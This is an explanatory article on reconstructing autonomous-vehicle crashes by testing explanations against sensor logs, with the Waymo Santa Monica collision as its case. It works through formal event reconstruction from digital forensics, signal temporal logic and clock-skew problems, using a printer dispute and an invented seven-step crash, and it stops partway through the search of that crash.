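# Reconstructing autonomous vehicle incidents by testing explanations against sensor logs

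## What does it mean to test an explanation of a crash against a vehicle's logs?

Crash reconstruction means inferring how a collision happened from the evidence it left. For most of the car's history, that evidence was skid marks, bent metal and the memories of bystanders. A vehicle with an automated driving system (the software and hardware that drives it without a human) also records what its sensors detected, what its software computed from that, and what the brakes and steering then did. To test an explanation of a crash against these logs, investigators state what supposedly happened precisely enough that the logs could conflict with it, then check whether they do.

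On 23 January 2026, a driverless car operated by the robotaxi company Waymo, with nobody inside, hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, pieced together an outline of the crash using footage from a school surveillance camera and the car's cameras. According to the NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the girl got out of the last of five cars queuing at a stop sign, moved to the front of that car and crossed quickly through the gap behind a Chevrolet Suburban. The Waymo car, coming the other way at 17 mph, braked and hit her near its right headlight. She reported minor injuries.

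Several explanations could account for that collision. The system may have detected her late. It may have detected her promptly but mispredicted her path, or predicted her path correctly but planned a response too slowly. The software may have requested hard braking and the brakes delivered less. Or everything may have worked, with too little room left to avoid her. Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) supports the last explanation, stating that the system detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. The NTSB agrees on the 17 mph and the braking but gives no speed at impact.

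The road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened its own investigation into a different question, whether the car was cautious enough for a street near a school at drop-off time. NHTSA's opening document, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), describes the girl running out from behind a double-parked SUV. Five weeks later, the NTSB, which had video, instead described a line of cars waiting at a stop sign. The discrepancy is small, but it affects what a careful driver would have expected on that street.

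Public investigations of this kind are still few. As of April 2026, NTSB's *Automated Driving Systems Investigations* listed four, two of them finished.

### How a driving system divides the work

Industrial driving systems usually split the task among modules, separate programs that each do one part and pass messages to the next. *ACAV* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2024) describes this arrangement and applies it to Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system. A localization module works out the vehicle's position, orientation and speed from satellite positioning and motion sensors. Perception combines that with camera and radar data and publishes a list of obstacles. Prediction attaches a likely path to each obstacle. Planning reads all of this, picks a high-level decision such as "yield" or "overtake", and turns it into a trajectory with a speed at every point. Control converts the trajectory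 into steering, throttle and brake commands. Each module publishes its output on a named channel that any other module can subscribe to.

This helps an investigator, because every handover between modules leaves a message to inspect. It also means that a fault can pass from one module to the next. In one simulated crash that Sun and colleagues analyse, the Apollo car decided to overtake a vehicle near an intersection while its prediction module was wrong about a second vehicle's path. By the time the module predicted that path correctly, the car was doing 39 km/h and was less than 14 metres from the second vehicle. The planning module then appropriately chose to yield, but the two still collided. An investigator who read only the end of the recording would see a sound decision made too late. Sun and colleagues attribute the crash to the wrong predictions, the decision to overtake and some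 skidding.

Studies of past bugs also suggest that the module where a failure becomes visible may not be the one that needs fixing. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026) cites a study that classified 499 bugs in the open-source driving systems Apollo and Autoware and found 13 root causes spread over components from perception to control. It also cites a study of 221 bugs in robot software, where failures often involved several communicating components even when the fix changed only one file.

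### What the car leaves behind

Raw sensor data is the most direct record of the scene in a vehicle's logs. It includes camera images, radar returns, and distance measurements from a lidar (a laser scanner), and it shows what was there to detect, regardless of what the software detected. An investigator needs this data to test any claim that the system did not see someone, because the software's list of obstacles can be empty whether the road was empty or the system missed a child.

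The module messages show how the software interpreted the sensor data. Apollo's recorder saves them while the system runs, including images and lidar clouds, according to Apollo 1000 Questions' *How to parse Apollo Record files* (2024), a community help page. *Simulation to Reality* (2025), a survey of testbeds for automated vehicles, describes how ROS 2, a common software framework for robots, also records message traffic in files called "bags" and can play it back. The sample file in the documentation of cyber_record, a tool for reading Apollo's files, covers 0.14 seconds, takes up 478 kilobytes, and holds 15 position messages, 15 vehicle-state messages, two prediction messages and one planning message.

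Those uneven counts make it harder to determine what the system had estimated at a given instant. Sun and colleagues divide a recording into 0.08-second frames and, when a channel published nothing during a frame, copy its last message forward. This is a reasonable fix, but a prediction in the aligned recording may be older than the position in the same frame.

Signals on a vehicle's internal network show what the machinery did. The car's control units exchange short coded frames, typically over a shared line called a CAN bus, that carry data such as speed, braking and steering. Mayer (2026), in *The Role of Vehicles in Digital Forensic Investigations*, notes that someone must first translate these frames into physical quantities, sometimes without the manufacturer's definitions, and that the clocks of different data sources may not be synchronized. Much of this data was meant for control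 or diagnosis rather than for use as evidence.

For a dispute about brakes, the most useful log records both the braking command and the car's response. *Minimalistic Autonomous Stack for High-Speed Time-Trial Racing* (2025) describes software for a driverless racing car whose status message includes the commanded brake value and the actual front and rear values, with similar pairs for throttle, steering and gear. An investigator can compare these values to tell whether no braking was commanded or the brakes did not respond. The paper also includes internal-network logs from a crash in September 2025.

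The event data recorder, which ordinary cars also carry, stores much less data. It typically shares hardware with the airbag controller and keeps a few seconds around a crash. Under the requirements that NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2024) set out to replace, it covers the last five seconds before a crash, recording twice a second up to seven signals: speed, throttle, brake, engine speed, anti-lock braking, stability control and steering. A typical event fills about 929 bytes. NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2026) phases in a requirement for 20 seconds at ten samples a second from September 2028. None of the seven signals shows what driving software perceived or decided.

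The Santa Monica figures show how little of a crash the recorder can capture. Slowing from 17 mph to 6 mph at 8 metres per second squared, which is hard braking on a dry road, takes about 0.6 seconds. At two samples a second, that gives one or two readings of a brake signal that records only on or off. There may be no record at all, because the recorder saves an event when the car's speed changes by 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds or when a restraint such as an airbag fires. Commenters on the NHTSA rule warned that a collision with a pedestrian may not trigger it.

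A full recording does much better. If every channel survived and every clock agreed, the five stories about Santa Monica would leave different patterns:

| Explanation | Perception messages | Prediction and planning messages | Brake command | Braking achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detected her late | She appears well after the images show her | No response until she appears | Late | Late |
| Misjudged her path | She appears promptly | Her predicted path stays clear of the car, then changes | Late | Late |
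| Planned too slowly | She appears promptly | Her predicted path crosses the car's, which keeps its speed | Late | Late |
| Brakes underperformed | She appears promptly | The planned trajectory slows at once | Prompt and hard | Weak |
| No room left | She appears promptly | The planned trajectory slows at once | Prompt and hard | Prompt and hard |

An event data recorder covers at most the right-hand column, where the first three explanations look identical. Investigators often still have to work through the other columns by hand. *A Systematic Mapping Study on the Debugging of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) lists reading an autonomous vehicle's logs by hand after an incident among the established techniques.

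### Evidence, system model and explanation

It is easy to slide from "the log has no obstacle at that moment" to "the car did not see her". The first is evidence, something a source recorded or reported. The second is an explanation, a candidate account of what happened. Getting from one to the other takes a system model: a description of the states the system can be in and the events that move it from one to another. (A perception module that drops distant obstacles from its list by design, for instance, would spoil the inference.)

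Digital forensics has long dealt with the gap between recorded data and past events. In *SoK*, a review of event reconstruction, Breitinger, Studiawan and Hargreaves (2025) define it as a technique for attempting to infer past activities from digital artifacts, and the word "attempting" seems deliberate. Inference is needed because, as Carrier explains in *A hypothesis-based approach to digital forensic investigations*, an investigator can look directly at a physical object, but many observations of a computer are indirect. Mayer writes the reconstruction of a vehicle incident as a function of the acquired data, the physical traces and prior knowledge, which includes the vehicle's architecture, its service documentation and the laws of physics. The system model is part of this prior knowledge and is easy to overlook.

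*Analysis of Evidence using Formal Event Reconstruction* (James, Gladyshev and colleagues, 2013) illustrates the method with a printer dispute taken from earlier work. Alice and Bob share the cost of a printer. Alice says she never uses it, and Bob says he saw her collecting printouts. Their statements are the explanations to test. The evidence is the printer's job directory, which contains only two deleted jobs, both Bob's. In the system model, which comes from the manufacturer, the printer puts each new job in the first free slot and accepts one job per user at a time. After printing, it marks the slot as deleted but keeps the owner's name.

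If Alice had never printed, Bob's jobs would have arrived one at a time, and each would have gone into the first slot and overwritten the one before. Two slots were used, so two people must have had jobs waiting at the same time. One of those jobs must have been Alice's, and a later job of Bob's overwrote it.

The directory contains nothing about Alice, so Bob's two entries are evidence about her only if we rely on the manufacturer's description of how the printer fills its slots. If the real firmware works differently, the same directory could clear her. A crash investigation depends even more on such descriptions. We can call a brake command 0.3 seconds after the first detection slow or normal only by comparing it with a description of how fast that system usually responds, and the people who can write that description usually work for the company under investigation.

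### Contradicted, consistent, or consistent along with rivals

The evidence contradicts an explanation if the model allows no run of the system that both follows the explanation and produces that evidence. The explanation is consistent with the evidence if the model allows at least one such run. Rival explanations may also be consistent with the same evidence.

A contradiction between an explanation and the logs is the strongest result, though it depends on the model and on the evidence being genuine. James and colleagues' conclusion that Alice "must be lying" seems a little too strong. The same research group is more careful in DFIRE's *Automata Intersection to Test Possibility of Statements in Investigations*, which says a statement that conflicts with the observed final state "should therefore be investigated further". Mokhov (2009), in *The Role of Self-Forensics in Vehicle Crash Investigations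 and Event Reconstruction*, lists what a conflict might mean for a car: a component may have failed, an eyewitness may be lying, the manufacturer's specification may be wrong, or the investigators may not have enough evidence yet.

If an explanation is consistent with the logs, the events it describes could have happened, but they may not have. Vague explanations pass this test easily. In the printer case, Bob's statement that both of them used the printer allows any event any number of times, so James and colleagues find that it rules out nothing and therefore passes. "The software made a mistake somewhere" would pass in the same way for nearly any robotaxi crash. Passing gives an explanation some support only if it made a specific claim that the logs could have contradicted, such as the moment of detection to within a tenth of a second.

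Even if a precise explanation is the only one the logs haven't ruled out, it has been compared only with the alternatives somebody thought of. If nobody in Santa Monica had considered weak brakes, a late stop would look like a software problem by default.

When evidence is thin, several explanations usually fit it. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), which compares automated vehicles' crashes with those of human drivers, gives the example of crash reports that say "the AV was towed from the scene". A tow fits a wrecked car, but it fits equally well a car with a sensor knocked out of calibration, or an undamaged car whose operator forbids it to resume a trip after any contact. The paper calls the tow "the single most over-read signal in these narratives". Testing the explanations takes an observation that fits some of them but not others, such as a separate statement that the car could not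 be driven, rather than more reports of towing.

Some claims about a crash cannot be tested this way. Waymo says that, according to its peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit the girl at about 14 mph. No recording from that morning can directly contradict this, because the claim is about a hypothetical driver.

### From computer crime to cars

This way of testing explanations comes from computer crime investigation. In 2004 Gladyshev and Patel proposed modelling a suspect computer as a finite state machine, a system with a limited number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. Investigators would work backwards from the state in which they found the computer, using witness observations to rule out impossible histories. *Intensional Cyberforensics* (2013), Mokhov's doctoral thesis, calls this the first formal approach to cyberforensic analysis. Gladyshev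 (2006), in *Adding real time into state machine analysis of digital evidence*, extended the theory to real time, which any application to a moving car would need. The method was hard to apply to large systems because the number of states grows exponentially, and James and colleagues thought even simple real systems hard to model. In 2009 Mokhov proposed building the method into road vehicles. Each sensor would be treated as a witness and its log as that witness's story. Engineers would write the system model during the design phase, and after a crash they would encode their theories and use software to check them against all the stories together. Mokhov was still finishing the language for this, Forensic Lucid, and its compiler, and he left large realistic cases for future work. He also wanted manufacturers or an outside certifying agency to confirm that the logging worked as intended, so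 that a company could not keep incriminating evidence out of its own cars' logs.

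## How is an explanation written as a sequence of observations?

Before software can compare an engineer's theory of a crash with what the sensors recorded, the theory and the recordings need a common notation. Gladyshev devised one, and Mokhov extended it for Forensic Lucid. His thesis, *Intensional Cyberforensics*, gives the fuller version. Its basic unit is the observation:

`o = (P, min, max, w, t)`

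*P* is a property that some source reports. The observation means that *P* held continuously for at least *min* steps and at most *min* + *max* steps. The credibility weight *w*, from 0 to 1, is how much investigators trust the report, and *t* is the clock time at which the observation began. Investigators can omit *w* and *t*, and an omitted *w* counts as 1. So `(object, 5, 0)` means that the property `object` held for exactly five steps and that investigators fully trust the report.

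The name *max* is misleading because it refers to the possible extra duration, not the longest one, so `(object, 5, 2)` means five, six or seven steps. Gladyshev called this part *opt*, which is clearer. The order of the parts also varies between papers. Mokhov put *t* second when he proposed the method for road vehicles.

Durations are counts of steps in the system model, and steps can vary in length. In Gladyshev's model of the printer, a step passes only when someone submits a job or the printer takes one, so a weekend with no printer activity counts as zero steps. In a car incident, however, half a second in which nothing changes may be central to the investigation. The simplest way to account for that time is to divide the recording into slices of equal length and count each slice as a step, even if nothing changes in it.

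The property *P* can be a value in a log, the state of a component, an event, or some combination of these. Gladyshev formally defines *P* as the set of all computations that have the property, where a computation is a course the system could follow from a given moment. A stretch of the system's history explains the observation if its length is within the limits and, at each of its steps, the course the system follows from there on belongs to *P*. Because every property is represented as a set of computations, a brake reading and a bystander's statement can be used in the same calculation.

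Investigators still have to choose *P* carefully. If the perception log shows an object in the obstacle list, an investigator who records "a person was in the road" as evidence has assumed part of the answer.

### Sequences, gaps and uncertain durations

An observation sequence is one source's observations in time order. Each observation begins the moment the one before it ends, so a period that the source missed must still appear in the sequence. It is written as `(anything, 0, infinitum)`, an observation that any behaviour satisfies and that can cover any number of steps, including none. Here *infinitum* is a whole number larger than the length of any history that could have happened. Gladyshev shortens this observation to `$`.

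An evidential statement collects all the sequences about one incident. Their order doesn't matter, since the sources covered the same events in parallel. A single run of the system model must explain every sequence from start to finish. If no run can, the evidential statement is inconsistent.

The printer dispute between Alice and Bob comes down to three sequences:

| Source | Observation sequence |
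|---|---|
| Manufacturer | `(both slots empty, 1, 0) $` |
| Investigator | `$ (both slots show Bob's deleted jobs, 1, 0)` |
| Alice | `(Alice adds no job, 0, infinitum) (both slots show Bob's deleted jobs, 1, 0)` |

Gladyshev writes Alice's claim as a sequence of observations, the same form as the evidence. To test the claim, Gladyshev looks for a run that satisfies this sequence and the other two.

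Mokhov, Paquet and Debbabi (2009), in *Reasoning About a Simulated Printer Case Investigation with Forensic Lucid*, write Alice's property differently, as a list of the events her claim allows, which are Bob adding a job and the printer taking one. This is equivalent only because their model has three kinds of event. If someone added a fourth, such as a user cancelling a job, the list would commit Alice to denying that too, so it is safer to write down what a claim rules out.

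The thesis also works through a blackmail case in which most of the history is unobserved. Mr A admitted writing a letter to a company director but said somebody else had added the threats while he was abroad. On his computer, the police found a fragment of the threats in the unused end of a disk block that held an unrelated letter. His account becomes `$ (unrelated letter written, no threats in the block) $ (threats in the block) $`, where each `$` is an unobserved stretch and each observation in brackets lasts one step. The account makes only two claims and puts them in order, but that is enough that the evidence on the disk could contradict it.

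An uncertain duration stands for several possible sequences. `(A, 3, 0)(B, 2, 0)` can only mean AAABB, but `(A, 1, 3)(B, 1, 2)` allows A to last one to four steps and B one to three, which makes twelve sequences, from AB to AAAABBB. A run fits the observation sequence if it fits any of the twelve. Other sources can rule some out. For example, if a second log fixes the total at five steps, only AABBB, AAABB and AAAAB remain. Without such evidence, the number of sequences grows quickly. Ten observations, each with three possible lengths, stand for 59,049 sequences.

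A single run may also fit a sequence in more than one way when two properties overlap. Suppose a car's speed over four steps is 18, 15, 9 and 7 mph, and a witness reports that it was going under 20 and then under 10. The third step, at 9 mph, could belong to either part of the statement. Both readings describe the same history, so they count as one explanation.

### Putting every module on the same steps

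A person writing a witness statement can choose its steps, but a driving system's modules publish messages whenever they are ready. In *Runtime Verification Containers for Publish/Subscribe Networks*, Mehran and Ulus (2024) ran Autoware with a simulator and monitored nine kinds of message. In one setup, steering reports arrived about 24 times a second and vehicle-status messages about three times. Their monitor, a program that checks formulas against a stream of data, needed a single synchronized stream in which every entry had a value from every source.

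To get it, they used a matching policy called ApproximateTime, which groups messages with similar timestamps and uses each message only once. The slowest source therefore limits how many groups can form. At three groups a second, most of the steering reports are left unmatched and dropped. That may be harmless in a routine health check, but after a crash it could hide a 0.2-second jab at the brakes. The policy also combines at most nine messages, while a typical Autoware set-up has nearly 100 programs exchanging data.

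*LatestTime*, a newer policy, keeps every source's most recent message and issues a full set whenever any source publishes. Sun and colleagues did much the same when they copied old messages forward into empty frames. This avoids dropping messages, but *A Survey of Real-Time Support, Analysis, and Advancements in ROS 2* (2026) points out that the policy doesn't limit how far apart in time the messages in a set may be. It is probably still the better choice for crash work if investigators keep the original timestamps, because they can then see how stale each value was, whereas a message discarded during alignment is harder to notice.

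The acceptable time gap between sensor messages depends on the vehicle's speed. *Understanding Time Variations of DNN Inference in Autonomous Driving* (2022) describes a system that treats messages as simultaneous if they are less than 100 milliseconds apart. In that time, a car covers about 0.76 metres at 17 mph, the speed of the Waymo car in Santa Monica, and 2.9 metres at 65 mph. *The Matter of Time* (2021) explains that when the gap between camera and lidar data exceeds a tolerance that depends on the vehicle's speed, the boxes around the same object in the two sources no longer overlap. A timing fault in an aligned recording could therefore look like a perception fault.

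### Turning signals into properties

Speeds, gaps and brake pressures vary continuously, even when every source uses the same time steps, but a property either holds or doesn't. Signal temporal logic (STL) is a language for writing such properties as formulas about signals that change over time. Maler and Nickovic introduced it in 2004, according to the review *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026).

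The simplest STL formula compares a signal with a constant, for example "the gap to the pedestrian is more than 2 metres". Larger formulas join such comparisons with "and", "or" and "not", and with operators for time. "Always" and "eventually" apply to an interval, such as the next three seconds. "Until" links two conditions. *Runtime Monitoring of Distributed Cyber-Physical Systems Without a Global Clock* (Koll and Abbas, 2026) uses a definition in which one condition has to stay true until some moment in the interval when the other becomes true. *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) adds two operators for the past, "historically" and "once". These suit an investigator, who starts from the impact and looks back, for example with "once in the last two seconds, the planner commanded braking".

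STL also gives each formula a robustness value, which measures by how much the formula holds or fails. For a single comparison this is the margin, so a gap of 2.6 metres against a minimum of 2 metres has a robustness of +0.6. "And" and "always" take the smallest value among their parts, "or" and "eventually" take the largest, and "not" reverses the sign. The formula holds if the value is positive and fails if it is negative. If the value is exactly zero, *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (2026) calls the result inconclusive, while the paper on driving scenarios counts the formula as satisfied.

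If a formula requires both a gap in metres and a deceleration in metres per second squared, taking the smaller of the two margins compares quantities in different units. The driving-scenario paper divides each margin by a typical scale for its quantity. The choice of scale can't turn a pass into a failure, because it doesn't change the margins' signs, but it can change which part of the formula appears to fail by the most.

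*Hierarchical Fault Localization for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) turns Apollo recordings into time-aligned traces and extracts signals such as speed and distance. It then uses STL monitors to find the interval in which a formula's robustness stays below zero. A six-step interval becomes the observation `(rule violated, 6, 0)`. This conversion discards how far the rule was broken, so a car that came a centimetre too close for six steps and one that came three metres too close for six steps produce the same observation.

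### When a threshold or a clock changes the verdict

One possible explanation is that the software requested braking and the brakes delivered too little. An investigator might test it with the formula "within 0.3 seconds of the command, deceleration reaches 3 metres per second squared". In a hypothetical log, the readings at 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 seconds after the command are 0.4, 1.6, 2.8, 4.1 and 5.5. The "eventually" operator, which expresses "within 0.3 seconds", takes the largest margin in that interval, 2.8 minus 3, or −0.2, so the brakes fail the test. With a threshold of 2.5, they pass with a margin of +0.3.

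Now suppose one control unit stamps the command and another stamps the deceleration, and their clocks may differ by a tenth of a second. If the brake sensor's clock is ahead by that much, the reading stamped 0.4 seconds was taken at 0.3 seconds.

| Brake sensor's clock | True reading at 0.3 seconds | Robustness, threshold 3 | Robustness, threshold 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the command's clock | 2.8 | −0.2 | +0.3 |
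| 0.1 seconds ahead | 4.1 | +1.1 | +1.6 |
| 0.1 seconds behind | 1.6 | −1.4 | −0.9 |

Clock accuracy matters more than the threshold here, because deceleration is rising steeply at the moment being tested. Unfortunately, that is also when a brake test is most useful.

Koll and Abbas show that if each clock stays within some bound of the true time, two events recorded on different clocks could have happened in either order when their timestamps are within twice that bound of each other. With a bound of 0.05 seconds, every row of the table is possible. They count a formula as satisfied if at least one permitted alignment of the clocks satisfies it, so the brakes pass. *Approximate Distributed Monitoring under Partial Synchrony* (2024) instead uses three verdicts: true if the formula holds under every alignment, false if it fails under every alignment, and unknown otherwise. By that definition,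 the result is unknown with either threshold.

For a crash, "unknown" seems the fairer report. The looser definition is still useful because it matches what it means for an explanation to be consistent with the log. An investigator has to apply it to both a claim and its opposite. These readings are consistent with both "the brakes responded in time" and "the brakes responded late".

Two conditions may each hold under some alignment of the clocks while no single alignment satisfies both, a problem Koll and Abbas describe for formulas that join conditions with "and". After a crash, an engineer might rule out a brake fault by supposing that the brakes' clock ran ahead, then rule out a fault in another component by supposing that the same clock ran behind. Each argument looks fine alone, but the two rely on contradictory assumptions. Koll and Abbas restrict their version of STL partly because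 keeping track of every alignment soon takes too much computation. An evidential statement avoids this error as long as the system model includes the clocks, since one run has to explain all the sequences at once.

The review of temporal logics also describes temporal robustness, which measures how far a signal can be delayed or advanced before a formula's verdict changes. It helps with a constant clock error, but real clocks drift by different amounts at different times, which Koll and Abbas say is why they couldn't use it.

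Investigators can write uncertainty about timing into the notation as extra duration. If a clock error, or a reading close to the threshold, could move the boundary in `(brakes off, 4, 0)(brakes on, 3, 0)` by one step either way, the notation becomes `(brakes off, 3, 2)(brakes on, 2, 2)`. For an incident that lasted seven steps, this allows three possible sequences instead of one. The test is then weaker, because more explanations will fit.

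### Seven steps before an impact

This example combines these pieces in an invented crash short enough to check by hand. The crash lasts seven steps, with the impact at the end of step 7. A person is in view from step 3 onwards.

In the system model, perception lists an object in every step in which someone is in view. The tracker links detections in successive steps into a track, its record of one object over time, and a track counts as settled from its second consecutive step. The planner commands braking one step after any step with a settled track, and the brakes act one step after the command. So if an object appears in step *n* and nothing interferes, the track settles in step *n* + 1, the command goes out in step *n* + 2 and the brakes act in step *n* + 3.

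Only two faults are possible. The tracker may restart its track, which makes the current step the first step of a new track, or the planner may hold back a command. A hold lasts two steps and blocks any command due in either. Each fault can happen more than once.

After the crash, investigators have this evidence:

| Source | Observation sequence | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Perception log | `(nothing, 2, 0)(object, 5, 0)` | An empty obstacle list in steps 1 and 2, an object in steps 3 to 7 |
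| Network log | `(no command, 6, 0) $` | No brake command in steps 1 to 6, no record of step 7 |
| Brake sensor | `(brakes off, 7, 0)` | No braking before the impact |
| Planner log | `$` | The log did not survive |

The unobserved stretch at the end of the network log must be one step long, because the perception log and the brake sensor both cover seven steps. The network log alone would allow any length. A command may or may not have been sent in the unobserved step.

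The planner log is written as `$`, which adds no information, because nobody can read the log. Writing it as `(no decision, 7, 0)` would mean that the planner did nothing, which could contradict a correct explanation. The perception log shows that the list contained an object, but not whether it was the same track from one step to the next, so it would not reveal a restart.

Three explanations are on the table, each as a sequence over the same seven steps:

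| Explanation | Observation sequence |
|---|---|
| The car never saw the person | `(nothing, 7, 0)` |
| The brakes failed | `$ (command, 1, 0)(brakes off, 1, 5)` |
| Nothing was faulty | `(no restart and no hold, 7, 0)` |

"The brakes failed" needs the most interpretation. Brakes are also off when nobody asks for braking, so the sequence must include a command in some step from 1 to 6, followed by at least one step in which the brakes should have acted but stayed off. A command in step 7 wouldn't count, since the impact comes before the brakes could respond. "The car never saw the person" also needs interpretation. An investigator who means "saw the person late" has to say how late. For example, `(nothing, 4, 2)(object, 1, 2)` describes a detection at least two steps after the person came into view.

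The list of possible faults also affects how much a test can prove. Neither a restart nor a hold can blind the perception module or disable the brakes, so no run of the model includes either failure, and the test would reject both explanations whatever the logs contained. Rejecting an explanation is evidence against it only if the logs would still rule it out after an engineer added the missing fault to the model.

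"Nothing was faulty" is difficult for a different reason. Like Alice's claim, it is about events, and no surviving log records restarts or holds. The evidence can therefore contradict it only through the consequences the model predicts, in this case the step in which a fault-free system would have commanded braking.

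## How does a computer check an explanation against the evidence?

The logs of the seven-step crash and the three explanations for it are now in the same notation, so a program can compare them. The procedure comes from Gladyshev and Patel's 2004 work, which *Intensional Cyberforensics* describes in detail. They treat each piece of evidence as a restriction on what the system could have done. Any history that satisfies all the restrictions may be what happened.

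### Working back from the final state

The investigator first models the system as a finite state machine. Its transition function, ψ, gives the next state for each combination of state and event. A run is a path through the machine's states.

Investigators usually know how an incident ended better than how it began, so the program searches backwards. It uses the inverse transition function, Ψ⁻¹, which takes a set of states and returns every state that could have come one step earlier. A state and an event lead to exactly one next state, but a state may have several possible predecessors, and the program has to follow them all. If a state has no predecessors, that branch of the search ends.

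Take the observation sequence `(A, 3, 0)(B, 2, 0)`, which means AAABB. The program starts at the last step with every state the system could be in and keeps only those with property B. It applies the inverse function to find the candidates for the step before, and again keeps those with B. Then it does the same for the three A steps. If the set becomes empty along the way, no run fits and the program can stop. Otherwise, the final set contains the possible starting points of the incident. (Strictly, the sets contain computations, each of which is a state together with the course that follows it, so the program doesn't lose the route it has traced.)

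When durations are uncertain, the program repeats the search for each combination of lengths and merges the results.

With several sources, the program finds the runs that fit each source's story, then combines the results. Two stories are compatible if they cover the same total number of steps and share at least one starting point. In one of the thesis's examples, the first source's two observations last four steps each, and the second source's three observations last five, two and one. Both stories total eight steps, and their results share two starting points, so two runs fit both stories.

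Gladyshev's *Probabilistic reasoning for digital forensics* describes a test in two steps. The investigator first finds every run of the model that agrees with the evidence. If there are none, the evidence contradicts the model. Otherwise, the investigator checks whether any of those runs also agrees with the hypothesis. If at least one does, the hypothesis is plausible, which is all this test can establish in its favour. The order matters because an investigator who adds the hypothesis at the start and finds no run can't tell whether the hypothesis is wrong or the evidence already conflicted with the model.

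### The printer case, one event at a time

The method's standard demonstration is the dispute over whether Alice ever used the printer, which most later researchers in the field have reworked. The investigator found that every slot in the job directory was empty except the first two, so the model only has to include those two. Each slot is either empty or holds a job from Alice or Bob that is waiting or deleted, which gives five possibilities per slot and 25 states in total. The three possible events are Alice adding a job, Bob adding a job, and the printer taking a job.

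The search starts from the state the investigator found, with one of Bob's deleted jobs in each of the two slots. The last change must have been the printer taking one of these jobs from its slot.

If it was the second slot, Bob had a job waiting there while the first slot held a deleted one. New jobs go into the first free slot, so this could only have come from a state in which Bob had two jobs waiting. The printer never allows that, so this branch is impossible.

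So Bob's last job was in the first slot. Before he submitted it, that slot was empty or held a deleted job of Bob's or Alice's. It can't have been empty, because the printer would not have used the second slot while the first had never held a job. A deleted job of Bob's leads back to the state where the search began, so it gets the program no closer to the start. The remaining possibility is a deleted job of Alice's, and from there the program reaches the empty printer in four more steps. Read forwards, the shortest history is:

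| Event | First slot | Second slot |
|---|---|---|
| (new printer) | empty | empty |
| Alice adds a job | Alice's, waiting | empty |
| Bob adds a job | Alice's, waiting | Bob's, waiting |
| Printer takes a job | Alice's, deleted | Bob's, waiting |
| Printer takes a job | Alice's, deleted | Bob's, deleted |
| Bob adds a job | Bob's, waiting | Bob's, deleted |
| Printer takes a job | Bob's, deleted | Bob's, deleted |

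There are also longer histories, because both of them could have printed any number of times.

The evidence and the model therefore agree. Next, the investigator adds Alice's claim by removing the event in which she adds a job. Now no run leads from the empty printer to the state that the investigator found. At least one run did before the investigator added the claim, so the claim causes the conflict.

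### Turning testimony into an automaton

In 2009, James and colleagues developed a variant that uses automata instead of searching backwards. Automata are simple machines that read a string of symbols and accept or reject it.

They write each transition as a triple: the state before, the event and the state after. The printer has 75 triples, one for each combination of its 25 states and three events. A history is a string of triples, and the system's automaton accepts a string only if each triple begins in the state where the previous one ended. An extra start state allows a history to begin in any state.

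A witness statement becomes a second automaton, which accepts every string that fits the statement. Question marks stand for whatever the witness didn't see. The manufacturer's statement, for example, fixes the first state as two empty slots and leaves the rest open. The automaton for Alice's statement accepts any string in which she never adds a job.

Intersecting two automata produces a third that accepts only the strings both of them accept. James and colleagues first intersect the system with the manufacturer's statement and the investigator's observation, then test each user's account against the result. Adding Bob's statement removes nothing, but adding Alice's removes every route to the final state.

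A finite automaton can represent an infinite set of histories, so the program doesn't have to try one length after another. The method also needs only the forward transition function. But James and colleagues point out that it can show that an event was impossible, not that it definitely happened. They conclude that it suits only the defence, which can cast doubt by finding another possible history. After a crash, the company that built the driving system would often be the defendant.

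Their conclusion seems too pessimistic. If the model is right and the search has found every run that fits the evidence, then any event that occurs in all of those runs did happen. Gruber, Humml and colleagues (2023) made this idea precise with two definitions. Sufficient evidence of an event is a condition that can hold only if the event has happened. Necessary evidence is a condition that always holds once the event has happened, so if the condition doesn't hold, the event didn't happen. To find both kinds, they used NuSMV, a model checker, which is a program that tests whether every run of a model satisfies a formula.

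Gruber (2024), in *Evidential Relevance and Expressiveness of Digital Traces*, lists the evidence sufficient to prove that Alice printed. Any job in the second slot is enough, even one of Bob's, whatever the first slot holds. Gruber found no necessary evidence, because later jobs can overwrite every slot. A completely empty directory would show that nobody had ever printed. Once anybody has printed, the directory can prove that Alice did but not that she didn't. Any log that a system overwrites may have the same limit.

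### What Forensic Lucid adds

Mokhov's language, Forensic Lucid, descends from Lucid, a programming language from the 1970s. In these languages, the value of an expression depends on its context. For example, "it is raining" may be true in one city on Tuesday and false in another. Mokhov uses the evidence as the context. In the printer program, the expression `alice_claim @ es` evaluates Alice's claim in the context of the evidential statement `es`. The result is a list of true or false values, along with any backtraces that support the claim.

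This makes the case shorter to write. The original Common Lisp program takes 6 to 12 printed pages, while the version by Mokhov and colleagues takes two. Their language also supports credibility weights, which Gladyshev's method lacked. The thesis adds encoders, programs that translate the output of some network tools into observation sequences, so investigators don't have to do it by hand.

The investigator still has to write the system model, and in Forensic Lucid that means both the forward function and its inverse. Even for the two-slot printer, the inverse function has 13 branches. Mokhov and colleagues acknowledge that writing the two functions needs to become easier. If the inverse is missing a branch, the program loses every history that passes through that branch and gives no warning, so it may evaluate a true claim as false. James and colleagues avoid this risk because they don't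 need an inverse.

Mokhov and colleagues did not formally prove that their language is equivalent to Gladyshev's method, leaving that for future work. They also describe the results "true" and "false" as "guilty" and "not guilty". This overstates the finding, because "true" means only that at least one backtrace is consistent with the claim.

### Searching the seven-step crash

In the invented crash, a person is in view from step 3 and the impact comes at the end of step 7. The model needs two clarifications before a program can search it. A hold can begin only in a step when a command is due, and a second hold can't begin until the first has ended.

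The check follows Gladyshev's order and starts with the evidence. The perception log shows an object from step 3 onwards. If this log is the only evidence, 44 runs of the model are possible, which differ in when the tracker restarts and when the planner holds back a command.

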